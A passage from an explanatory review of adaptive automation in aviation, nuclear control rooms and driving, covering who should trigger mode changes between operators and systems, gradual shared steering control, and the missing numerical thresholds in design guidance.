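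Most of this is still provisional. EASA proposed its detailed specifications in November 2025, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of the concept paper's third issue, which covers level 3 for the first time, and accepted comments until 12 August. Level 3 would include operations in which the user is remote or absent.

### Should the system control the adaptation?

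O'Hara and Higgins also record a disagreement between researchers about who should control mode changes. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would leave decisions with the operator at first, except for safety responses. Steinhauser and colleagues, in eight principles from 2009, would have the system control the adaptation, with the operator able to intervene when the system fails to recognise new conditions or demands.

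Steinhauser and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that letting the system allocate tasks reduces the operator's load, as Rouse also argued. The second is that operators are more satisfied and motivated when they keep control, "or perceived control". This second reason is a weak basis for a safety system, because an operator who only feels in control can't stop a wrong change.

For now, O'Hara and Higgins side with Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo. They doubt that designers can yet build what Steinhauser and colleagues recommend, because monitoring operators in a control room is difficult. They also find considerable support for operator-commanded changes and say it is unclear why system-triggered changes would be better. They add that the exception for safety responses already exists in many systems, including nuclear plants.

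The two positions are closer than they look. O'Hara and Higgins read Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo as recommending changes that the operator commands. But Parasuraman and colleagues also accept a system that announces a change and makes it unless the operator objects. In that arrangement, the system starts the change and the operator can stop it, much as Steinhauser and colleagues want.

The remaining dispute is over who has to notice a mistake, and when. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo want the system to let the operator refuse each change before it happens. Steinhauser and colleagues rely on the operator to see that the system has missed something, which the crews in several of the accidents could not do in time. Letting the operator refuse therefore seems safer when the operator can respond, and it fits Clamann's finding that people did better with suggested changes than with imposed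 ones. Neither approach helps an operator who can't respond, which is why the exception for safety responses matters.

In the reactor designs that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed, operators command every mode change that the reviewers count as adaptive, so the dispute over who should decide doesn't arise. The reviewers don't expect control rooms to use other triggers for these changes soon.

### Changing the shares gradually

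All these arrangements treat a mode change as a single step. Husam Muslim and Makoto Itoh, who study driver support systems in Japan, propose increasing the system's share of control gradually instead. A simple version would mix the two steering commands:

steering angle = (1 − *s*) × driver's command + *s* × system's command,

where *s* is the system's share. Suppose a driver steers 10 degrees towards a lane that another car is about to enter, and the system's command is to go straight. If *s* is 0.2, the car steers 8 degrees. As the other car gets closer, *s* might rise to 0.8, and the car would steer only 2 degrees. The driver has more chance to notice the system's influence and change course before losing most of the control.

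The drawback of this version is that the front wheels no longer follow the steering wheel. Designers can avoid this with soft protection of varying strength, in which the system applies more force to the steering wheel as the danger grows. The driver and the system then move the same wheel, and the driver can feel when their inputs conflict.

Drivers may still need time to learn how such a system behaves. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh had 42 people drive a simulator in four stages over a month. Collisions fell as soon as the drivers had the system. Their understanding of the system and trust in it improved with further use and training.

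Gradual change is also hard to fit into the NRC's rules. If *s* can take any value, designers can't define what each party does in every mode, and there is no single moment of change for the interface to confirm. Investigators would also find it harder to establish who was steering, which matters for assigning responsibility. Gradual change also takes time, so it wouldn't help a pilot near V1, who must either reject the takeoff or continue it.

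For about ten years, researchers at Delft University of Technology held debates in front of students on the broader question of whether people and automation should share control or trade it. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink published the arguments in 2023 in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. One of them argues that sharing control through forces on the steering wheel can remedy problems of automation such as drivers losing awareness and skill. Another replies that trading control is the more promising way to make roads safer.

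The case for sharing is that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel stay in practice and can feel when the system is about to do something odd. The objection is that a driver who has to keep steering gets little relief, and the system can never be safer than a pair that includes an inattentive person. The three agree that trading works better when the surroundings are simple, and sharing when they are moderately complex. This is plausible, since a car can drive itself on a quiet motorway but may need the driver to notice what it has missed in busier traffic. But surroundings can change within seconds, so a car that used both would still have to decide when to switch between them.

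### Agreed conditions and missing numbers

The guidance points to broadly the same four conditions for giving a system more authority, although no single document covers them all in detail.

| Condition | What the guidance favours | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A chance to object, unless there is too little time to decide | How many seconds are enough |
| Reversibility | An override for changes the operator did not request | How quickly and easily it must work |
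| Reliability | More authority where uncertainty and risk are low | How often the system may be wrong |
| Operator state | More help when workload is high | The workload at which help should start |

O'Hara and Higgins list three more gaps in the guidance for designers: how many modes operators can manage before the system becomes too complex, how to set the thresholds that trigger a change, and how long a mode should last before it can change again. The experiments on switching frequency tested only a few intervals on simple tasks, so they can't establish a general minimum time between changes.

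Some fields set numerical limits. Reactor designers allow 30 minutes before operators must act, UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over, and airliners have load limits in g. These figures concern physical limits or operators who may be unable to respond. No comparable figure exists for an operator who is awake but overloaded, because the right threshold depends on the task, the person and how good the system is.

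The FAA suggests finding such thresholds separately for each system, possibly through simulation. This is sensible but expensive, and the thresholds may not hold for a different crew or a later version of the software. Many standards require designers to evaluate how they have divided the work between people and automation, but O'Hara and Higgins found that these standards don't specify a method for doing so.
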